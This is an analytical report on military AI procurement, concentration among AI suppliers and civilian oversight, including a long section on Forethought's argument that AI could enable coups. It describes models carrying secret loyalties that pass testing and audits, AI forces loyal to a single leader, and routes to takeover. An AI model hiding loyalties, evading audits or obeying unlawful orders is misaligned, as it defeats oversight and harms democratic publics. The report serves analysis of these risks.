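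The report of the Kherson shutdown rests on anonymous sources and SpaceX disputes it, but Musk confirmed the refusal over Crimea. That refusal alone shows how much power the owner had. Musk reasonably feared escalation, and SpaceX had never promised to support an attack on a fleet. A government might have made the same decision, but Musk held no public office, and neither the Ukrainian nor the American legislature had any say in it. A company that had sold Ukraine artillery shells could have refused to send more, but it could not have stopped the army from firing those already delivered.

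In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was paying SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, but kept the terms secret. Isaacson writes that SpaceX sold the US military full control over some of the terminals and services, so that Musk would no longer decide where they worked. That September the US Space Force signed its first contract for Starshield, a military version of Starlink, worth up to $70 million.

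These contracts moved part of the decision from a company's owner to American officials. That strengthened civilian control in the United States, but Ukraine still depended on someone else's consent. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. The power to disable terminals also helped Ukraine in early 2026, when SpaceX restricted service there to registered terminals and cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones.

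### NATO and Poland buy Maven

NATO's procurement agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System for the alliance's operational headquarters in March 2025. The purchase took six months from defining the need to signing the contract, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history, and the agency did not publish the price. NATO has no parliament that votes on its budget. National legislatures contribute money to common funds, and their members can question their own ministers, but none approves a purchase like this one the way a Bundestag committee approves German drone purchases.

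Poland bought Palantir's Maven system for its own forces in November 2026 (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026). The contract is worth $300 million over five years (Warsaw Business Journal, *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir*, 2026). Sharing software should make it easier for Polish, American and NATO staffs to work from the same picture of a battlefield. But Poland now also depends on Palantir's cooperation and, because the company must obey American export law, on Washington's.

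### The frontier-model contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses for their frontier models (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies would build agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, for work such as intelligence analysis and logistics. All four contracts were other transaction agreements.

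At the end of 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal website where its staff could use Google's Gemini model, and later added other companies' products. More than 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). That figure may exaggerate how much the military relies on the site. The website Live in the Future compared the number of users with the number of their requests and concluded that most had probably logged in only once.

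Classified networks matter more for military power, because intelligence staff and commanders plan operations on them. OpenAI agreed to provide its models on these networks in late February 2026, as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Live in the Future adds Oracle, for a total of eight. SpaceX was included as an AI developer because it had taken over xAI that February, so a single company, controlled by Elon Musk, could now supply the US military with rockets, satellite communications and a frontier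 model.

### What the contract records disclosed

The Pentagon said little about the 2025 contracts when it signed them. The public could read parts of them more than a year later because the news site The Intercept had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The site received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026).

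Besides supplying software, all four companies had agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in crisis simulations and forecast the risks of future models. In return, officials could brief them on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract let the company place engineers with military units, including regional commands.

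This exchange makes sense because few officials understand frontier models as well as the people who build them, and a developer can't make a useful tool without knowing what soldiers do. But the Pentagon was taking advice on AI strategy and the dangers of AI from companies that hoped to sell it more AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the government should use independent assessments instead. Eisenhower's warning about a scientific-technological elite fits this arrangement better than his more famous warning about arms makers.

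Some executives also advise the military in uniform. In 2025 the Army commissioned leaders from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, according to Toh and Ayoub. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies. The Truman Committee had objected that the dollar-a-year men could hardly help favouring their own industries, and that objection did not depend on their signing contracts.

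The most disputed passage concerns refusals. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and a model may also refuse a legitimate military request that looks similar. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this version was a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract did not include it.

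The evidence on whether OpenAI agreed to the clause is mixed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew this hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. But OpenAI's denial is specific, and the Pentagon supports it. It is safe to conclude that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but only the full signed contract could settle whether OpenAI agreed to it.

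A low refusal rate could be harmless if it only stopped a model from refusing ordinary questions about explosives. It could also remove a check that still works when a human supervisor is careless or acting illegally. Outsiders can't tell which the Pentagon intended because the government redacted the surrounding text. It also redacted all of a section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which may include one.

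### How concentrated the spending is

Federal spending data give a mixed picture of concentration. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) counted 1,743 federal AI contracts, with $7.2 billion committed and a potential total of $91.8 billion if agencies used every option. Defence accounted for 98.9 percent. About 87 percent of the suppliers held only one or two contracts, which Brookings takes as a sign that the market is young and agencies are still experimenting.

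The number of suppliers is a poor guide to who receives the money. In 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. That maximum equals about 11 percent of the potential value of everything Brookings counted. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for nine AI companies that had recently won awards from its AI office or owned large stakes in winners.

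Traditional arms makers are still far larger suppliers. Toh and Ayoub calculate that Lockheed Martin received $76 billion in defence contracting revenue in fiscal year 2025, about 84 times Palantir's $903 million. Palantir and the drone maker Anduril, which received $912 million, are growing much faster. In a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's defence revenue rose by 54 percent and Anduril's by 143 percent. Revenue alone understates AI companies' importance to the Pentagon, because a commander can direct very expensive aircraft through fairly cheap licensed software such as Maven.

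The companies also have ties to one another that a list of contracts doesn't show. Toh and Ayoub note that the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for important components, and that Anthropic reached military users through Palantir and Amazon. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares data for military models. A start-up that wins a contract can still pass some of the money and control to a larger company.

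### What each side would lose

A supplier's bargaining power depends partly on what each side would lose if they failed to agree. Suppose that Google and the Pentagon disagree about a contract term and Google walks away. It gives up at most $200 million. Its parent company, Alphabet, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026):

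$200 million ÷ $205,000 million ≈ 0.1 percent

At that rate, Alphabet spends $200 million about every eight and a half hours. The contract is even smaller relative to revenue, which is a fairer comparison because capital spending is not income. It runs for two years, so it is worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.025 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue of more than $400 billion.

Lockheed Martin depends far more on government sales. The US government accounted for 73 percent of its $71 billion in sales in 2024. It can bargain hard over F-35 spare parts, as its fees for readiness showed, but it can't give up the Pentagon as a customer without becoming a very different company. Palantir falls between the two, with about 55 percent of its 2024 revenue from governments.

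These figures probably overstate how easily a technology company could give up military work. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) argues that such companies want this work as a hedge against poor profits from civilian AI, and because it brings subsidies, further contracts and diplomatic help abroad. Google shares a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three rivals. The government also controls exports of AI chips and can use its legal powers against a company that refuses its terms, as it did against Anthropic.

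The Pentagon's own losses when a supplier leaves matter just as much, and they depend mostly on how many other suppliers it has ready. If Google left a network where OpenAI's models were already working, staff might lose a few weeks. When Claude was the only model on the classified systems, Anthropic's departure threatened commanders' daily work, although its contract was no larger than Google's. Officials can therefore gain more bargaining power by keeping a second model connected than by offering the first supplier more money.

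### Frazier's warning of a military-AI complex

In November 2024, the law professor Kevin Frazier predicted in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (Frazier, 2024) that military demand would entrench a few AI companies, naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a small group of other large technology companies. He was responding to a Biden administration memorandum telling security agencies to adopt frontier models faster. Training a leading model already cost upwards of $100 million, and the cost was growing perhaps 2.4 times a year, so he thought smaller developers could not compete and faster procurement would favour the companies that already had such models. He compared the result to Boeing, whose troubles had become a national security problem because the Pentagon had so few alternatives.

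The agreements of May 2026 are weaker evidence against his view than they first seem. They cover eight suppliers, more than the Pentagon has for missiles, satellites or ships, and these include two young companies, Reflection AI and xAI, which was founded in 2023. But new companies still needed billions of dollars to enter the market. Reflection had raised $2 billion in the previous year, and xAI had the backing of one of the richest people in the world.

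The eight companies also do different jobs. Nvidia mainly makes chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mostly rent out computing power. CSIS describes only three of the companies with classified agreements as frontier developers: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. If those three shared the market equally, the concentration index would be 3,333, the same as the lowest possible figure for tactical missiles. The real shares are not public. Some of the companies also own stakes in others. Microsoft holds about a quarter of OpenAI, for example, and Nvidia has invested in Reflection.

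Frazier was therefore largely right about how few companies could supply frontier models, but less right about which of them would benefit. He feared that a handful of AI companies would gain power without being accountable to voters. Eighteen months later, the Pentagon left one of the three companies he had named off its list, a decision Congress had not voted on.

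## The argument that AI lets a few people rule without the help of many

The Pentagon and its AI suppliers can bargain because each needs the other, and both need thousands of employees. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a more alarming argument about a future in which a president or company head needs hardly anyone. The report, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

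The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence. Parts of the argument also require drones and robots that can fully replace soldiers. No such systems existed in 2025, but many researchers and industry leaders thought they might exist within five or ten years.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but officials would not cooperate, workers across the country went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, special forces did not carry out a planned assault on the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup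 failed.

People often obey. Most German officers and officials served Hitler after 1933. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units did not intervene. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Someone planning a coup there would have to persuade many people who are likely to report it.

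Advanced AI could let a few people rule without persuading many others to help them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, each working day and night. That estimate assumes that AI will by then use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which is uncertain. But the argument would also hold with far fewer copies.

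### A calculation about refusals

The more people an unlawful order depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of *n* people, and each independently refuses with a probability of 1 percent. The chance that nobody refuses is then 0.99 to the power *n*. The middle column of the table gives the results.

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses, if each decides independently | Chance that nobody refuses, if doubts are shared |
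|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% |

However, soldiers do not decide independently, because they hear the same broadcasts, obey the same officers and watch what the others do. The right-hand column assumes that half the time everyone believes the order is lawful and nobody refuses. The other half of the time people have doubts, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing. The average rate of refusal is still 1 percent, but a thousand people now provide little more protection than a hundred. This is why the leaders of a coup try to seize broadcasters and choose loyal units. The soldiers' influence on one another can also work against the leaders, because one open refusal may encourage hundreds more.

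The calculation also assumes that a single refusal is enough to matter. A commander can often replace one reluctant soldier, but the only engineer who understands a system is harder to replace, and someone who has already called a journalist is harder to silence.

Soldiers can each decide whether to obey an unlawful order, but if an AI model accepts one, nearly every copy of that model will probably accept it too. A model that reliably refused such orders could therefore be a stronger check on them than a human army. The outcome would depend on how the developer trained the model and what the customer asked for, so the disputed wording on "minimal refusal rates" in a version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract matters.

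Software has already reduced the number of people involved in some military decisions. With the Maven Smart System, an Army corps in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had once occupied more than 2,000. If each person had a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses would be 82 percent for 20 people and about two in a billion for 2,000. This comparison exaggerates the change, since most of the 2,000 never had to approve a strike, and people still fly the aircraft and load the bombs. But the protection that human refusal still offers depends on how many people must consent to an operation, which is a smaller number than the size of the army.

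### Forces that obey one leader

The most direct danger is that a military replaces soldiers with AI systems that obey one leader, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. This could happen legally and openly. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so can reasonably ask that military AI systems follow their orders. Officials might train a system to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, then deploy it during a confrontation with a rival power before anyone has settled the question.

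Deciding whether an order is legal would be difficult even without time pressure. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree about what is legal, and a drone may have too little information to judge. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to its human operators, which no longer works if the operators are gone. Machines could instead be designed to judge legality themselves, but few commanders would trust a weapon that might refuse an order in battle.

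Loyal AI in civilian departments could also help a president who never used force. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every political opponent for minor offences, and there would be no officials to leak the plan or carry it out slowly.

Democratic oversight would lose its informants first. The Truman Committee learned about defective aircraft engines and falsified steel tests from people who worked in the plants, and an AI workforce loyal to its manager would not have reported them. Congress would also have less influence through spending, because it can stop paying soldiers but cannot easily disable machines the military already has, just as cutting next year's F-35 order does not ground the existing jets. The Senate's vote on a defence secretary would matter less if the president could give orders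 to the machines directly. Legislators would have the most influence while officials were still deciding whom an AI system should obey, but that decision is part of the requirements stage, where legislators have usually had little say.

Generals have strong reasons to resist such a system, since it would make them dispensable as well. Forethought expects competition between countries to overcome much of this caution. That is plausible in a war, but no country has automated enough of its army to test how officers would behave.

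### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Such a system would seem to work for the army that bought it while serving someone else, like a spy. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the most likely person to arrange this, though an official, an employee or a foreign government might also try.

Military AI could be compromised long before the military buys it. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If the models doing this work had a hidden loyalty, they could pass it on to later models, including some used in weapons. A procurement officer might then inspect the final product carefully and still miss the hidden loyalty.

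Testing and auditing fail to expose a disloyal AI system. Such a system could pass every trial run by the Pentagon's independent testing office, because its owner would want the armed forces to buy it. An auditor looking for overcharging can compare a bill with the supplier's records, but cannot simply read whom a model serves from its billions of numerical weights.

Some evidence suggests that auditors could find such loyalties if they had enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only use the model and did not find it. But the teams knew they were looking for something suspicious, and the model was much weaker than the models Forethought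 worries about. Building hidden loyalties into a prominent model in 2025 would also have taken so much technical work that employees would probably have noticed.

The military often has the weaker kind of access because it rents frontier models and the developer keeps the weights and training data. It lacked the technical data to repair many F-35 parts for a similar reason. Officials could use rival models to check a supplier's work, but only if the rivals are about equally good and independently made. In February 2026 the Pentagon's classified networks had only one frontier model, so officials there could not do this.

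### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. This could happen if fewer companies can afford to compete. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research might also pull ahead, or a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons.

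Access could narrow inside a company as well. Developers have good reasons to keep dangerous capabilities away from the public and most of their own staff. These restrictions might not apply to a chief executive who asked for an unmonitored version to save time, or to a president who demanded one on national security grounds. If AI took over the research, fewer employees would know what the newest model could do. When Forethought published its argument in April 2025, no rule required American companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

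Exclusive access to AI for weapons design would weaken the legislature's power of the purse. A private army has been almost impossible to hide because building one takes so many people and so much time. The B-1 bomber had suppliers in 48 American states, and even Hitler's rearmament, much of it paid for outside the published budget, involved many thousands of workers who could see what they were making. A company that used AI to design weapons and robots to build them might need neither public money nor many employees. Congress could not stop such a project by withholding funds. A head of state might instead misuse procurement procedures to equip a personal guard, in which case contract records and reports to Congress would be the main safeguard.

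Exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy would put the specialist staff on whom legislators rely at a disadvantage. A president with a far better AI adviser than anyone else could use it to find gaps in the law, draft justifications, time announcements and divide opponents faster than auditors and committee lawyers could respond. It is unclear how large this advantage would be, since politics also depends on luck and stubborn people, and Forethought acknowledges the uncertainty.

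Cyber attacks could defeat civilian control of weapons. Legislators might approve and fund a weapon, have it tested and put it under a lawful chain of command, and then lose it to someone who hacks it. The risk would be greatest if many autonomous weapons ran software from one developer, because they might share the same weaknesses. Supplier concentration therefore makes an illegal seizure of power easier, even when the supplier has done nothing wrong.

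These dangers can reinforce one another. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could use them to hide loyalties that nobody else could detect, and a president with the best AI strategic adviser could use it to get obedient systems into the armed forces.

### Industrial growth

A few people could also gain control over a country without a coup. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimated that the total cognitive work AI can do was growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI contributes about as much as human researchers, overall research effort would therefore start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

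People who make this argument expect AI to make industry expand rapidly. Today a country that wants to double its factories must also find workers for them. If robots could build and run factories, including factories that made more robots, the shortage of workers would no longer limit growth, although shortages of land, energy and materials still would.

Suppose a country produces 100 units of industrial output a year. One company makes 1 of those units and doubles its production every year, while everyone else's production grows by 3 percent a year. After seven years the company makes 128 units and the rest of the country combined makes about 122. The company has outgrown the rest of the country without breaking any law, and has probably paid a lot of tax.

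These growth rates are invented, but they show how an advantage could become decisive without any single event that would alert a legislature. Forethought points out that a factory for general-purpose robots or drones could quickly switch to weapons. Laws on defence production mostly apply once someone orders a weapon, so they would not cover the period when the capacity was growing. A government also has leverage over Lockheed Martin because Lockheed needs its orders, but it would have less over a company that supplied most of what the country used.

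In this example, the government would still have seven years to tax, regulate or break up the company. The industrial argument therefore depends on how fast the company grows, whether politicians notice its growth, and whether they have become too dependent on the company to act.

### The slow loss of bargaining power

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served ordinary people partly because they needed those people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices. AI could take over these roles one at a time, and each replacement might be sensible. Citizens could then keep the vote but lose much of the practical power that made governments listen, even if nobody intended this.

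Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Their rulers need less from taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. Forethought suggests that a government that could raise most of its money by taxing a few AI companies might have less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Norway, an important exception, has remained a healthy democracy since it found oil in 1969, which suggests that institutions can survive easy revenue if they are strong before it arrives. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and tax officials, so its example doesn't test the whole argument.

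Handing work to machines is also different from losing control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger comes when these no longer offer a realistic way to reverse the handover. For defence production, this suggests asking whether the armed forces could still operate without a particular system, such as Maven.

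### Faster research inside one company

In November 2026, evidence appeared on whether AI is speeding up AI research, as proponents of these arguments expect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

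The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike most work in a ministry or on a battlefield. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. Such extrapolations are fragile, but the feedback they assume, in which AI speeds up AI research, is already happening.

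Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its review of the company, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She noted that Anthropic had written in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" it. In an amended filing dated 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

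The terms of the investigation matter as much to democratic oversight as its results. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a reasonable commercial and safety concern, and few companies have let outsiders see so much. But the public and any legislator who relied on the published version had to trust METR's summary of evidence they could not examine. METR itself worked with what Anthropic agreed to show it, without the power the Nye Committee had to subpoena a shipbuilder's accounts.

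In the spring of 2026 Anthropic also withheld a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. This was sensible, and it involved far more people than the small groups that worry Forethought. Still, a private company decided who could use a militarily important capability and who could protect themselves against it, using criteria that no legislature had set.

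There is less evidence that AI can replace whole workforces. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from the researchers' own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. They concluded that AI could not yet automate their work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If a president replaced the civil service with AI in 2026, many government functions would soon stop working.

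### How quickly other developers catch up

If rivals soon match every new capability, exclusive access cannot last long. The best evidence that they do comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the typical gap at about four months.

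The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity, one of the fields that matter most for seizing power. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, whose weights were published in November, matched a June model from Anthropic on three simulated networks.

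These short lags are strong evidence against a lasting monopoly on released capabilities, but weaker evidence about capabilities that companies have not released. Raschka measures each lag from the proprietary model's public release, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model catches up three months after the release, the company has had a seven-month lead.

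Faster research also makes each month of lead more valuable, because the same lag in time can mean a larger gap in capability. If the leading developers now progress twice as fast as in 2024 and the open-weight developers stay 93 days behind, the gap equals about 186 days of progress at the 2024 pace.

A published model also doesn't give everyone the same power. Anyone can download the weights, but running a million copies takes data centres that few organisations own. Publication doesn't ensure that the people who need protection will use the model, either. American auditors or military testers might hesitate to rely on a Chinese model to check an American one, which would leave them with the longer lag of about six months. Governments can also restrict publication. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

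The spread of AI weakens the threat from a president or chief executive with exclusive access, but it may strengthen the threat from people nobody is monitoring. AISI warns that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. A small group with no position in government or industry could then attempt attacks that once required a state.

### Factories, chips and institutions

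Critics can reasonably object that greater intelligence does not remove the physical limits on production. New chip factories and major weapons take years to build, and a chief executive's secret drone army would need motors, explosives and electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They expect faster progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, than in those that need slow or expensive experiments.

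Physical limits are a good reason to doubt the most dramatic scenarios, particularly the hidden build-up of a private army, but a much weaker reason to doubt the others. A president could put obedient AI systems into weapons the government had already bought, and an attacker could break into an existing system without building a factory. Physical bottlenecks can also concentrate power, because whoever controls scarce chips decides who can run AI on a large scale.

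The more hopeful objection is that institutions adapt. Congress responded to overcharging with the cost-data law, to dishonest weapons tests with an independent office and to bribery with new limits on officials. These reforms worked reasonably well, but each came after the damage was done. A legislature could not respond to a successful coup in the same way, because it might no longer have the power to act.

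Even reforms that come in time would have to cope with faster change. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's technology compressed into ten years while people think no faster than before. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They compare this to technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If military technology developed ten times faster, as much would change between annual defence budgets as now changes in ten years. The comparison is too pessimistic if lawmakers prepare, because they could meet more often and use AI to read contracts. But the Bundestag committee that had to judge dozens of weapons purchases in a year shows how little spare attention lawmakers have at present.

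### The argument for a single national project

Fear of an AI-enabled coup could become a reason to concentrate power. If the head of an AI company might build a private army or hide loyalties in military software, a president can argue that the government should take over the leading developers. By 2025, a congressional commission had called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Supporters could argue that a single project would reduce reckless competition and make it easier to protect the models from foreign spies.

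Forethought accepts those advantages but generally opposes a single project because it would increase the risk of a coup. No rival developer would be as capable of checking the project's models for secret loyalties. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best systems, and the armed forces would depend entirely on it. The proposed remedies would mostly spread access and authority among companies, officials, legislators and auditors.

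The American atomic programme offers evidence for both sides of this dispute. It kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, and no president used them to seize power at home, but the congressional committee that was supposed to supervise the programme promoted it instead. Nuclear weapons were of little use for governing a country, and the programme needed many thousands of employees, but a national AI project might produce systems that could help a president rule with far fewer people.

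Emergency restrictions raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Officials may have good reasons to limit a dangerous model to a few trusted users, or to control which companies may sell to the military. Either decision can protect the country from a reckless company while making national defence depend more on the deciding official's judgement.

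## The executive's wider powers over the arms industry, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the US executive gained more freedom to choose weapons suppliers, buy shares in them and spend money that Congress does not review every year. Congress granted part of this freedom in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon took the rest by changing its internal rules and reading older laws more broadly. Most of the changes apply to missiles and minerals as much as to software, but they matter for AI because the officials who gained this freedom also buy frontier models.

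### The case for speed

Military operations in 2026 showed that US munitions stocks were low and that factories had little capacity to refill them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform* says a new capability can take more than a decade to reach the armed forces, by which time the threat has changed. GAO puts the average for major programmes at more than 12 years.

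Competition with China adds to the pressure. Chinese companies dominate the supply of several minerals used in magnets, batteries and missiles, and private investors have little reason to open a mine that a Chinese producer can undercut. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, expects rebuilding these supply chains to take more than ten years, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s investment deals draw congressional scrutiny* (2026). If the government waits for private investors to rebuild them, they might not be ready when a war starts.

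### What the 2026 defence law changed

The NDAA that the president signed on 18 December 2025 draws on the House's SPEED Act and the Senate's FoRGED Act (Thompson Hine, 2026). Negotiators dropped some of the more ambitious ideas, according to *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025). The final law raised several thresholds steeply. The figures below come from two law firms' summaries, Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) and, for the last row, Taft's *FY26 NDAA*.

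| Rule | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Company must certify its cost data | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Government accounting standards apply to a contract | $2.5 million | $35 million |
| Company must follow the full set of accounting standards | $50 million | $100 million |
| Approval limit for awards without competition | $10 million | $100 million |

The cost-data threshold was $100,000 in 1962, or a little over $1 million at today's prices, so Congress has raised it by much more than inflation. TransDigm's overpriced spare parts show the risk, since nearly all the orders fell below the $750,000 threshold then in force. A sole supplier can now avoid the rule on an order worth $9 million. But small contracts take up a lot of negotiators' time, and the rule still covers the large ones. The new threshold applies only to contracts signed after June 2026, so it is too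 early to say whether the time saved is worth the overcharging.

The law also exempts "nontraditional" defence contractors from certifying cost data and from several rules on accounting systems. A company qualifies if it has had no contract subject to the full accounting standards for a year, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Even a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, can qualify if it sells the government only commercial products and works under other transaction agreements. Officials who want to see an exempt company's costs can waive the exemption, but only if a senior contracting official agrees and Congress receives notice.

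These cost rules change little for the frontier-model contracts and the Maven licences, which were already outside the cost-data law. A change to follow-on contracts matters more. If a company has won a competition for a commercial product, officials can now give it the production contract without holding a second competition. Previously they could do this only for products they considered innovative. They must still justify the decision, but they can now more easily turn a small software trial into a large purchase.

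Congress also changed the role of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the panel of officers that approved the F-35's upgrade. The council must now focus on gaps in military capability and on technology that might fill them, and consider what industry says is available. This reform addresses a real problem, because overly prescriptive requirements delay weapons, but it also lets suppliers influence what the military decides it needs before any elected politician has seen a budget request.

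Some provisions tightened control. The Pentagon must list the technical data it holds for major weapons and identify any data it lacks for repairs, though Congress dropped a broader right to repair. The law also requires a common framework for evaluating and buying AI models.

### The AI strategy and the testing office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026 without needing a vote in Congress. It set a goal of giving staff the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release. It named seven flagship projects, including one on drone swarms and one on AI agents for planning military campaigns, and required monthly progress reports to the deputy defence secretary. It also gave officials 180 days to put an any-lawful-use clause into AI contracts. The clause lets the military use a model for any purpose the law allows.

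The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive internal requirements unless a statute imposes them. Congress can therefore protect a safeguard by writing it into law, but many rules on military AI, including the main directive on autonomous weapons, exist only as Pentagon policy. Hegseth reasoned that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using AI systems that do not behave exactly as intended. That may be true of a program that summarises supply reports, but it is much harder to defend for one that recommends targets.

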